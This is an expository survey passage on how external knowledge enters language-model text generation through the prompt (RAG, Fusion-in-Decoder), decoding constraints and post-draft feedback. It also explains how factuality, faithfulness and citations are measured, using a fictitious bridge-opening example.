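# Three ways external knowledge enters text generation: in the input, during decoding, and after the draft

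## How a language model writes, and how factual errors are measured

Knowledge-enhanced text generation means giving a language model facts from outside the model when it produces text. A language model is a program, today almost always a large neural network, that continues a text by estimating what is likely to come next. It learns grammar and many facts from training on an enormous body of writing, but its knowledge has gaps and mistakes. It produces false sentences as fluently as true ones, and its training data stop at some date. Researchers and companies therefore connect models to encyclopedias, databases and search engines, whose contents can be added before the model writes, while it writes, or after it has finished a draft. *A Survey of Knowledge-Enhanced Text Generation* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) defines the general task as producing an output Y from an input X with the help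 of additional knowledge K.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x, the network computes a probability for every token, and these probabilities add up to 1. A separate rule then picks one token. The program appends it to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this until the rule picks a token that marks the end. This step-by-step choice is called decoding.

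The probability of a complete answer y is therefore a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.5, and the second has probability 0.4 given the first, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The probability of each token depends on the prompt x, so a change to the prompt can shift every later choice. After the first token, it also depends on the tokens already written, including any mistakes. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked biographies written by the chatbots of the time and found markedly more errors in the later parts than in the openings. They suspected that early errors spread and that the facts late in a biography tend to appear less often in training data.

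In training, developers adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the training text as probable as possible. The resulting probabilities do not measure truth. A year that often appears near a bridge's name in that text will get a high probability after the name, whether or not the bridge opened that year.

In an invented example, someone asks a model when a certain bridge opened. According to the official record, construction began in 1928 and the bridge opened in 1931. The model has no access to the record. Its probabilities for the answer, with each year treated as a single token, are as follows.

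| Answer | Probability without the record | What happened that year, according to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0.60 | nothing |
| 1931 | 0.25 | the bridge opened |
| 1928 | 0.15 | construction began |

The bridge, the record and the numbers are fictitious. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produces 1934 every time. Sampling, which draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, produces 1931 in a quarter of attempts. 1931 is the correct year, and the model gives it the second-highest probability. Of the two wrong answers, 1934 appears nowhere in the record, while 1928 appears there as the date of a different event. A check that only looks for the year in the record would therefore catch 1934 but miss 1928.

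### Knowledge inside and outside the weights

The 0.60 for 1934 reflects the model's parametric knowledge, which training stored in the weights. The record is external knowledge, which is held outside the weights in documents, databases or graphs. An archivist can correct the record without retraining the model, and a reader can check an answer against it. Research on answers that point to their evidence relies mostly on external knowledge. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers in that field and counted 126 approaches that use external sources and 25 that rely on parametric knowledge.

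Most collections are far too large to give a model whole. A system first needs retrieval, a search that takes the question and returns the few items most likely to be relevant, often short stretches of text called passages. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested question answering with a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their search returned the best 100 passages for each question, but the version of ChatGPT they mainly used had room for at most five. On one of their question sets, those five contained only 56.8% of the answers. Current models accept much longer prompts, but they still cannot use a passage that the search failed to find.

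A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. The bridge record would become two triples, "bridge | construction began | 1928" and "bridge | opened | 1931". A triple states the relation between the bridge and the year explicitly, so the model doesn't have to work it out from the wording, as it would with a passage. Still, 96% of the studies that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed cite text as evidence, and few cite graphs.

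### True, or true to the source

When a model is given a source, its writing can be judged for factuality and for faithfulness, which many researchers call groundedness. Factuality is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with the source, whether or not the source is right.

When a source is wrong, a text can be faithful to it and still be factually incorrect. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn triples about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. They also made false versions of the triples by swapping in other names, places and dates. One false triple put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013, so a model that wrote "2013" would have been faithful but factually wrong. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote the true year, 1620, which was a faithfulness error in this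 task. Such errors were uncommon. Across nine open-weight models, faithfulness was only about 0.05 points lower for false triples than for true ones, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The distinction goes back to research on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by neural systems of the time. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support. The researchers separated intrinsic errors, which misstate material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. Giving 1928 as the opening year would be an intrinsic error. An extrinsic addition can be true. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. However, over 90% of the extrinsic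 additions were false.

"Hallucination" is commonly used for both failures, so a claim to have reduced it means little unless the kind of failure is specified. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries would count that reply as a hallucination, but someone who works on general question answering would not. They propose specifying, for each test, what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

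A model that does well by one standard may not do well by the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's suite of factuality tests, which includes separate tests for recalling facts from the weights and for staying within a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the recall test (76.4% against 63.2%) but lower on the document test (69.0% against 74.2%).

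### Comparing answers with a key

For short answers, the oldest measure is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to one of the reference answers after software removes punctuation and articles. In the bridge example, "1931" is counted as correct but "in 1931" is not. *SQuAD* (2016), a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, made this measure standard. Even people's answers to its questions matched the references only 77.0% of the time, mostly because of inessential words. For example, one person wrote "monsoon trough" where another wrote "movement of the monsoon trough".

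Exact match can reject a correct answer because of its wording, and this affects models that write freely more than older systems that copied a span of the passage. In one question from a later edition of SQuAD, the reference answers all describe a round trip through the sites of Milan. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) point out in *SAGE-QA* that an answer describing the same trip in a different word order would score zero. They scored two recent models on 10,000 such questions, first by exact match and then with credit from a judge model for answers that meant the same as a reference. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85.21 to 92.81 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86.66 to 91.67, which reversed their ranking. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that, on 1,288 answers from older open models, exact match correlated with human verdicts at 0.22 and the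 best judge model at 0.85.

String matching can also accept a wrong answer. *CLEV* (2025) describes a case where a model gave 1944 as the start of a war and matched a reference where 1944 was the end. The risk is greater with looser versions that only check whether the reference appears somewhere in the text. The sentence "construction began in 1931 and the bridge opened in 1934" would pass such a test, although both claims are false.

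### Counting supported claims

A biography has no single correct wording, so Min and colleagues score longer texts claim by claim. Their measure, FActScore, has two steps. A person or a model first splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Then each claim is either supported by a chosen source or not. The score of a text is

(number of atomic claims that the source supports) / (number of atomic claims in the text)

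and the score of a model is the average over the prompts it did not decline to answer. The definition assumes that support is never debatable, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Applied by human annotators to biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source, it gave 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. Those are systems of early 2023, of interest now mainly because a search engine that could have copied the right page still left more than a quarter of the claims without support.

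This measures agreement with Wikipedia, so it reflects factuality only as far as Wikipedia is correct and complete. A true claim that Wikipedia omits counts as an error. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, about a quarter could be contradicted only by a whole page, often because the page left the claim out. One was that an actor had given money to charity, which the actor's page did not mention.

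A larger problem is that FActScore measures only precision, the share of a text's claims that are supported, and does not account for what the text leaves out. Suppose one model answers the bridge question with "Construction began in 1928 and the bridge opened in 1934", and another with "Construction began in 1928". The first scores 1/2, while the second scores 1 without answering the question. According to *Core* (2024), a biography of Joe Biden that consists of "Biden is a human" repeated ten times can also get a perfect score. A model that refuses every question makes no false claims, and *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) warns that some faithfulness scores would give it 100%.

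Precision alone leaves out recall, the share of the relevant facts that a text includes. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build a list of reference facts from retrieved documents, compute recall against it, and combine precision P and recall R into F1 = 2PR / (P + R). With two reference facts, the evasive bridge answer has a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. That score is still too high because both facts count equally, so they also weight each fact by its importance. If the opening year had weight 1 and the start of construction 0.25, the evasive answer's recall would fall to 0.2.

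It is hard to know what belongs on the list of relevant facts. One shortcut is to divide the number of verified facts, S, by a fixed target, K. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) gives the formula as min(S/K, 1), which gives full marks to any K true facts, relevant or not. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids the problem by using Formula 1 strategy, where the list is complete because timing data record every pit stop and tyre change. Among six leading models writing in Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and came last by F1. This result needs some care, because Grok led the next model in precision by only 0.001, and in English it covered 0.84 of the facts and came first by F1. Still, precision alone would not have shown how little it covered in Portuguese.

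### Support and citations

Checking claims by hand is slow, so most large tests use an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether a passage supports a statement. Maynez and colleagues found that these judgements matched human ratings of faithfulness more closely than counts of shared words did. An entailment model checks the statement only against the passage, so it will approve a false statement drawn from a false passage. It can also misjudge whether the passage supports the statement, and *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) reports signs that superficial cues in the wording sway automatic scores. General-purpose language models used as judges have biases too. When Kochelka and colleagues replaced their main judge, Kimi K3, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the apparent penalty for false triples rose from 0.049 to 0.177 on the same sentences. DeepSeek agreed less well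 with human raters, so the larger figure probably reflects the judge more than the writers.

Gao and colleagues use an entailment model to score citations, the references that a system attaches to its sentences. Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages, taken together, support them; a sentence without a citation scores 0. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence on its own and the remaining passages still support the sentence without it. If the cited passages together fail to support the sentence, all its citations score 0 for precision.

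Suppose an answer reads "The bridge opened in 1931, three years after construction began" and cites three passages. The first gives 1928 as the start of construction, the second gives the opening year, and the third lists tolls. Citation recall is 1 because the first two passages together support the sentence. Neither is enough alone, but removing either would leave the sentence unsupported, so both count as relevant. The list of tolls does not, so citation precision is 2/3. If the list of tolls is replaced with the full record, which contains both dates, either of the first two passages can be removed without losing support for the sentence. Both then count as irrelevant, even though each supports half the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks such partial support.

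Citation scores also don't measure the quality of the answer. A system that returns the top search result and cites it gets a nearly perfect citation score, so Gao and colleagues also report correctness and fluency. In their tests, the measures varied independently. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT with five passages in its prompt produced 40.4% of the expected short answers, and its citations fully supported 73.6% of its sentences. When it answered from its weights and a search added citations afterwards, it still produced 38.3% of the expected answers, but the share of supported sentences fell to 26.7%.

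## How the three ways are defined and told apart

A developer building on a language model can change three things without retraining it: the text the model reads, the rule that picks each token, and the text that comes out. External knowledge can enter at any of these points. Let x be the prompt, y the answer and K the external knowledge.

### Adding knowledge to the input

Input fusion replaces p(y | x) with p(y | x, K). It changes only the model's input text, not the weights or the decoding rule. In the simplest case, a program pastes a passage into the prompt next to the question. With the bridge record in the prompt, the probability of the correct year, 1931, might rise from 0.25 to 0.90, while 1934 falls from 0.60 to 0.02 and 1928 from 0.15 to 0.08.

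The wrong years are now unlikely but still possible. As Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation algorithms, the network gives every token a score, called a logit. To turn these scores into probabilities, it takes the exponential of each one and divides by the sum of the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so no passage, however clear, can rule a token out completely.

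### Constraining the choice of tokens

A decoding constraint leaves the prompt unchanged and changes how the program picks the next token. Welleck and colleagues describe such changes as adapters, functions that take the model's probabilities for the next token and return a new set to pick from. Many adapters use no outside facts, such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. An adapter belongs to knowledge-enhanced generation only if its result depends on the external knowledge K.

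A hard constraint gives probability zero to every token that K does not permit at that point. A soft constraint multiplies each token's probability by a positive weight w that depends on K. In both cases, the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1 (the sign ∝ means "proportional to"):

hard: q(yₜ) ∝ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) if K permits yₜ, otherwise 0

soft: q(yₜ) ∝ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · w(yₜ, K)

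Suppose the hard constraint permits only years that appear in the bridge record, and the soft constraint gives those years six times the weight of any other year.

| Answer | No constraint | Hard constraint | Soft constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1931 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 1928 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

Greedy decoding now produces 1931 under either constraint, but only because the model already preferred 1931 to 1928. Sampling under the hard constraint still produces 1928 three times out of eight. How useful a hard constraint is therefore depends on how well the permitted set fits the question. If K permits only the year in the triple "bridge | opened | 1931", the constraint rules out every wrong answer, unless the triple itself is wrong, in which case it rules out the right one.

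Often the requirement applies to a whole text rather than a single token. Welleck and colleagues write the goal as q(y) ∝ p(y | x) · c(y), where c scores the complete text and, for a hard constraint, is either 1 or 0. Decoding from left to right usually only approximates this goal, because the program picks each token before the later ones exist. Rejection sampling reaches it exactly by generating complete drafts and discarding them until one passes. In the bridge example, 40% of drafts pass, and the accepted ones contain 1931 and 1928 in the same proportions as under the hard constraint. However, Welleck and colleagues warn that the procedure may never finish, which is a risk when the model almost never writes a permitted text.

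Rejection sampling counts as feedback because it checks complete drafts. A constraint can aim at exactly the same distribution, but the two differ in when the program intervenes.

### Checking text that already exists

Post-generation feedback starts from a finished draft, or a finished part of one such as a sentence. It applies a score s(y, K), which measures how well the text agrees with the external knowledge, or a revision r(y, K), which returns a new text. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) split the process between a critic and a refiner. The critic takes the prompt and the draft and returns feedback, either as a number or as a written comment. The refiner takes the prompt, the draft and the feedback, and returns a repaired text.

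Their survey also covers critics that use no information from outside the model, as when a model is prompted to review its own answer. Welleck and colleagues call this intrinsic refinement, and they call refinement that adds new information extrinsic. The definition here includes only feedback that uses external knowledge.

With only a score, a program can choose among drafts but cannot improve them. If it samples five answers to the bridge question, the chance that at least one says 1931 is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. In the remaining cases, even a perfect scorer has no correct answer to choose. The program can also withhold every text that scores below a threshold. Everything it releases has then passed the check, but the check may be mistaken, and the user may get no answer.

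Revision can add a fact that none of the drafts contained. The refiner is usually also a language model that takes the draft and the evidence as input, so the revising step is itself a case of input fusion and can introduce new errors. It differs from input fusion before drafting because the search can be based on a specific claim in the draft, such as "the bridge opened in 1934", and not only on the question.

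### Who can use which

The three ways need different kinds of access to the model.

| | Access needed | When it can act | What it can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input fusion | the prompt | before the first token, or at a pause to add more text | the model received the knowledge | the answer agrees with it |
| Hard constraint | token probabilities, or a provider that applies the rule | at every token | the text stays within the permitted set | the permitted text is true or answers the question |
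| Soft constraint | token probabilities, or a provider that applies the rule | at every token | the chosen tokens become more likely | any particular answer |
| Feedback | the output; revision also needs a model or program to rewrite it | after a draft or a finished part | released text has passed the check | the check is right, or some draft will pass |

Token probabilities are the hardest of these to get. Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies increasingly withhold them from outside developers, for practical reasons and for security. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. A thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message typical of the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".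 (Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities.)

A company can instead apply a constraint for the developer. In November 2025 Anthropic introduced a feature that makes its Claude models' output match a JSON schema, a template that fixes an answer's fields and the type of value in each. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) records that the feature left its test phase in February 2026, and the company's technical documentation, *Structured outputs*, attributes the guarantee to constrained decoding. The guarantee covers only form, so a schema that requires the opening year to be a whole number would accept 1934 whether or not that is the correct year.

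### Where the division comes from

Early surveys divided the field differently, because researchers then usually trained the models they used. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) organised *Towards information-rich, logical text generation with knowledge-enhanced neural models* around the problems of selecting knowledge, understanding it, and integrating it into generation. Yu and colleagues, whose survey's journal version appeared in 2022, paid closer attention to integration. They sorted the general methods into specialised architectures, learning with knowledge, and inference with knowledge constraints, only some of which match the three ways.

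The closest match is a kind of learning that they call knowledge as condition, in which the model learns p(Y | X, K). This is input fusion, except that the model trains specifically for it, whereas a current general-purpose model can use a passage it has never seen before. Some of the architectures do something similar with extra network parts that read the knowledge separately. Others can copy words from it. In one such design, the probability of the next token is a mixture,

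p(yₜ) = m · p_generate(yₜ) + (1 − m) · p_copy(yₜ),

where the network itself computes m, the weight on ordinary generation. The effect resembles a soft constraint, since words in the source become more likely, but developers have to build and train the mechanism as part of the model.

Two other kinds of learning change the model's weights, so they don't correspond to any of the three ways. Learning with knowledge as the target trains the model to predict the knowledge itself, such as the fact behind a reply, alongside its main task. Learning with knowledge constraints adds a term to the training objective that rewards outputs consistent with the knowledge. These constraints apply only during training and don't restrict which tokens the trained model can generate.

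The section on "inference with knowledge constraints" is based on a single method, the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which differs from a modern decoding constraint. At each step, PPLM uses a separate classifier to work out which change to the model's stored hidden states (the numbers a network computes between its input and its probabilities) would make a desired attribute more likely. It then shifts the hidden states in that direction and computes new probabilities, but leaves the rule that picks the token unchanged.

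Yu and colleagues do not include revising a finished draft among their general methods. By 2023, Pan and colleagues had enough post-hoc methods to fill a table, and several of these used external knowledge. The practical reason they gave for leaving a model's weights unchanged was that outsiders often cannot fine-tune large closed models such as GPT-4. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists retrieval augmentation, decoding control, verification and response correction together as ways to reduce hallucination after the main training.

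### Other ways to divide the field

Many surveys classify methods by when they are applied. Pan and colleagues distinguish correction during training, during generation and after generation, which lets them compare repairs to the model with repairs to its output. But they count ranking finished drafts as correction during generation, because the system has not yet selected an answer. They also include in this category a 2023 method that checks each sentence against Wikipedia, corrects it, and feeds the corrected sentence back to the model before it writes the next. By the definitions above, both methods are feedback, and the sentence-by-sentence method also changes the input for later sentences.

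*Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods into inference, learning and validation. The scheme is based on why models make errors. A model may misread a question for lack of context, lack the knowledge to answer it, or fail to recall a fact. This is useful for diagnosis but doesn't clearly separate methods by when they act, because the validation class includes both a classifier that guides the text as the model writes it and systems that check claims afterward.

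A division by position in the network is more exact. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes integration at the input, intermediate and output layers. Input-layer integration joins documents to the question, and intermediate-layer integration adds knowledge to the hidden states. Output-layer integration acts on the logits, so it is a form of decoding constraint, and the scheme has no category for work on finished text. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of how graphs can help language models, lists knowledge added before, during and after training, through retrieval, and after generation, but has no category for decoding constraints.

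Methods can also be distinguished by how closely the model works with a knowledge graph, as Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) do in *LLM Inference Enhanced by External Knowledge*. In loose coupling, a program looks up triples and passes them to the model. In tight coupling, the model explores the graph itself, using what it has found to choose which relation to follow next. They judge tight coupling generally more accurate but also more complex. Both are often input fusion, so the three-way division does not capture this difference, which matters a good deal to anyone designing the search.

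### Four layers, and a test on images

Prasad, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) offer the most formal alternative in *Where Should Knowledge Enter?*. Their framework covers any generator that works in steps, such as a language model that adds tokens or a diffusion model that makes an image by gradually removing noise. At each step, a function with learned weights turns one intermediate state into the next, so knowledge can change one of four things.

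| Layer | What changes | Example for text | Counterpart among the three ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | the prompt or the finished output | pasting in passages, checking a draft | input fusion and feedback |
| Trajectory | the rule that leads from one state to the next | constrained decoding | decoding constraints |
| Latent | the intermediate state itself | editing hidden states | none |
| Parametric | the weights or architecture | fine-tuning | none |

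The scheme includes everything that the three ways leave out, and it explains why changing a rule differs from changing a state. A new rule applies again at every step, whereas later steps can weaken or undo a single edit to the state. But the scheme's "surface" layer combines two quite different operations, changing the input before the model generates anything and repairing the output afterward. Prasad and colleagues rate the whole layer as able to correct only errors that come from a missing or ambiguous prompt. That is plausible for changes to the input, but in their own experiment output repair also caught other errors.

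The experiment tested image generation, not text, and the errors were hateful images, not false statements. The external knowledge was a graph that linked hateful words and imagery to neutral alternatives. The researchers took 25,000 prompts from a safety benchmark, generated four images for each, and added three interventions one after another:

- Before generation, a program replaced hateful phrases in the prompt with neutral ones from the graph.
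- Late in generation, it compared a preview with hateful images in the graph. If the match was too close, it moved the process back to an earlier state, blended in a neutral image and resumed with neutral instructions.
- After generation, it divided the image into a grid of 49 patches and repainted any that looked closer to hateful examples than to safe ones.

A separate classifier flagged 31% of images from the image model SDXL as hateful when the model was used alone. The share fell to 17% with the change to the prompt, 11% with the intervention during generation, and 9% with the final repair. Prasad and colleagues report the total reduction, (31 − 9) / 31, as 70.97%. For an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share fell similarly, from 28% to 16%, 10% and 8%.

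Each addition helped, so the interventions complement one another to some degree. Their individual contributions are less clear. The prompt change accounts for 14 of the 22 percentage points, but it came first, when there was most to remove. The researchers did not report the other two interventions on their own, so the results do not rule out that a single layer would have been enough. The middle intervention changed both the state and the rule, so the effects of those two layers cannot be separated. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their account of token-by-token generators is less developed than their account of diffusion.

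### What the three ways leave out

The three ways exclude knowledge that enters through training, whether from the original training data, later fine-tuning, or knowledge editing, which alters selected weights to change particular facts. A model can use such knowledge without a search when someone asks a question, but correcting it means changing the model. In *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models*, a survey that draws on 184 papers, Yadav, Schindler and colleagues (2026) divide methods mainly into parametric and non-parametric. They count fine-tuning and knowledge editing as parametric, and retrieval and constrained decoding as non-parametric.

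Edits to hidden states are harder to classify. They don't change the weights and last only until the answer is complete, but they require access to the network's internals, which users of closed models don't have. Yadav and colleagues list steering, which pushes a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, among the parametric methods. Prasad and colleagues put direct edits to hidden states in their latent layer, separate from changes to the weights.

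## How knowledge is put into the input

Most systems that give a language model outside knowledge paste it into the prompt, next to the question. This is called concatenation, and it is the simplest form of input fusion. Combined with a search that finds the text to paste, it is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Researchers have also built models that read each passage separately or take in knowledge through extra parts of the network. Most current systems have gone back to concatenation, but these other designs are useful for understanding what it does and doesn't do.

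### From the question to the prompt

A basic system works in four steps.

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into chunks, often of about 100 words. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors go into an index.
2. When a question arrives, an embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the index returns the k chunks whose vectors are most similar.
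3. The program assembles a prompt from an instruction, the chunks and the question.
4. The language model reads the prompt and writes the answer token by token, as it would with any other prompt.

When a document changes, only the index needs updating, as *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) points out.

Splitting a document into chunks can lose context. If the sentence "It opened to traffic in 1931" lands in a different chunk from the name of the bridge it describes, a search for that bridge may miss the sentence. In their survey of RAG, Cheng and colleagues list several remedies, including late chunking, in which the embedding model processes the whole document before the program splits it. The vector for the sentence's chunk can then still reflect which bridge "it" refers to.

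Mathematically, only the prompt changes:

p(y | x, K) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | [K; x], y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here [K; x] is the retrieved text followed by the original prompt. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine et al., 2023) repeated the search every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens of the text so far as the query. Each new passage replaced the old one at the front of the input, so the model had to process everything after it again. Searching more often therefore took more computation, but it improved the model's predictions of the text. The search used BM25, an older formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, and in this setting BM25 worked better than three neural embedding models.

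Facts from a knowledge graph must first be converted to text, because a language model takes text as input. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) describes KAPING, a system that does this without training. It finds the entities named in the question, collects the triples attached to them in the graph, and writes each triple as a string. For the bridge, the strings would be "(bridge, construction began, 1928)" and "(bridge, opened, 1931)". KAPING puts the strings on separate lines above the question, under an instruction that presents them as facts useful for answering it.

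Popular entities have far too many triples to put them all in the input. In one of the question sets Baek and colleagues used, 27% of the questions came with more than 1,000 triples, most of them irrelevant. KAPING therefore embeds the question and every triple, and keeps only the triples most similar to the question. The bare triple format was still in use in 2026, when *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* gave models a list of bracketed triples followed by a question and asked for only the answer entities.

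### The original RAG model

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their model also concatenates, but with one passage at a time. A retriever gives each passage z a weight that depends on how well its vector d(z) matches the question's vector q(x):

p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

The generator, a 400-million-parameter model called BART, then processes the question once with each passage. This produces a separate set of probabilities for each passage, and the system averages them using the weights. Statisticians call this marginalising over the passages.

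Suppose the search for the bridge's opening year returns an encyclopedia article that gives 1931, with weight 0.7, and a travel guide that wrongly gives 1934, with weight 0.3.

| Answer | With the encyclopedia article | With the travel guide | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 1934 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1928 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The probability of 1931 is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.55. Greedy decoding now produces the correct year, although sampling would still give a wrong answer 45% of the time. The result depends heavily on the weights. If the retriever had given the travel guide the 0.7 weight instead, 1934 would have had a probability of 0.55 and 1931 a probability of 0.35. The weights are based on how well each passage matches the question, and a page with the wrong date can match as well as a page with the right one.

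For answers longer than one token, Lewis and colleagues offer two ways of averaging. RAG-Sequence assumes that a single passage lies behind the whole answer, so it computes the probability of the complete answer under each passage and averages at the end:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

RAG-Token averages afresh at every token, so different tokens can rely on different passages:

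p(y | x) ≈ ∏ₜ Σ_z p(z | x) p(yₜ | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Both are approximations because they sum over only the top k passages. With a one-token answer, as in the table, they give the same result.

RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token give different results when the facts are spread over several passages. Suppose a question asks when construction of a bridge started and when it opened, and the right answer is two tokens, "1928" and then "1931". One passage contains only the first date and another only the second, and each passage has weight 0.5. Suppose also that each passage gives probability 0.9 to the date it contains and 0.2 to the other. RAG-Sequence gives the full answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, since neither passage contains both dates. RAG-Token averages over the passages at each token, so it gives the answer (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2)² ≈ 0.30. Combining passages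 this way could also lead RAG-Token to join the start date of one bridge to the opening date of another.

Lewis and colleagues observed this switching when they used RAG-Token to generate a quiz clue for "Hemingway". The clue named two of his novels. One retrieved passage had the most influence as the model began *A Farewell to Arms*, and a different one did as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the influence of the passages evened out. The model apparently needed the passage only to start the title and could finish it from its weights. Consistent with this, BART alone completed a title when the researchers gave it the opening.

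The two versions also need different decoding. RAG-Token ends each step with a single averaged distribution, so any standard decoding procedure works. RAG-Sequence has no such distribution, so it has to generate candidate answers for each passage separately, score every candidate under all the other passages, and add up the weighted scores. A faster variant skips the extra scoring by assuming that a candidate has zero probability under any passage for which it was not generated.

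Lewis and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers, without labels for which passages were useful. If one passage makes the correct answer more probable than another does, training adjusts the question's vector so that the more helpful passage gets more weight. The passage vectors stay fixed, which avoids rebuilding an index of 21 million passages. To test whether the index could be swapped after training, they asked the model who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. It named about 70% of the office-holders correctly with the index from the matching year, but only 12% of the 2016 office-holders and 4% of the 2018 ones with the index from the other year.

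The averaging also works with models other than BART. *RA-DIT* (2023) applies it to Llama, a general-purpose model, by running one prompt per passage in parallel, so that no prompt exceeds the length limit. But averaging requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models no longer provide. Pasting all the passages into one prompt avoids this requirement.

### Reading passages separately and using them together

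Each prediction being averaged is based on only one passage, so the encyclopedia article cannot affect how the model processes the travel guide. In *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) proposed Fusion-in-Decoder, which removes this limitation without putting all the text into one long input.

It relies on an older type of model with two halves. An encoder turns each input token into a vector, and a decoder uses those vectors as it writes the output. It does this through attention, which gives every vector a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average. The encoder also uses attention, to relate the input tokens to one another.

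In Fusion-in-Decoder, the encoder reads each passage separately, together with its title and the question. The model then joins the resulting vectors into one sequence, and the decoder attends to all of them at every step, so it can draw on several passages at once.

Passages are encoded separately to reduce computation. Attention within a text compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Izacard and Grave used 100 passages of up to 250 tokens each. Encoding them as one text of 25,000 tokens would take 625 million comparisons in each encoder layer, while encoding them separately takes 100 × 250², or 6.25 million. Accuracy kept improving as the number of passages rose from 10 to 100, whereas the accuracy of most earlier systems, which copied an answer out of a passage, had peaked at 10 to 20.

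The encoder in Fusion-in-Decoder receives no information about a passage's position in the list, so the order of the passages doesn't affect the answer, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) explains. With plain concatenation, the order can affect the answer. However, Fusion-in-Decoder needs training for the task and must encode the passages again for every new question.

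A decoder given 100 passages at once may blend facts from unrelated sources, for instance by mixing up two entities. *Optimizing Factual Accuracy in Text Generation through Dynamic Knowledge Selection* (Qian, Dou and colleagues, 2023) addresses this risk with DKGen, a model that writes one sentence at a time. Before each sentence, DKGen scores every passage by its relevance to the question plus its relevance to the text so far, and gives the decoder only the few with the highest scores. It can then attach those passages to the sentence as references.

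### Fusion inside the network

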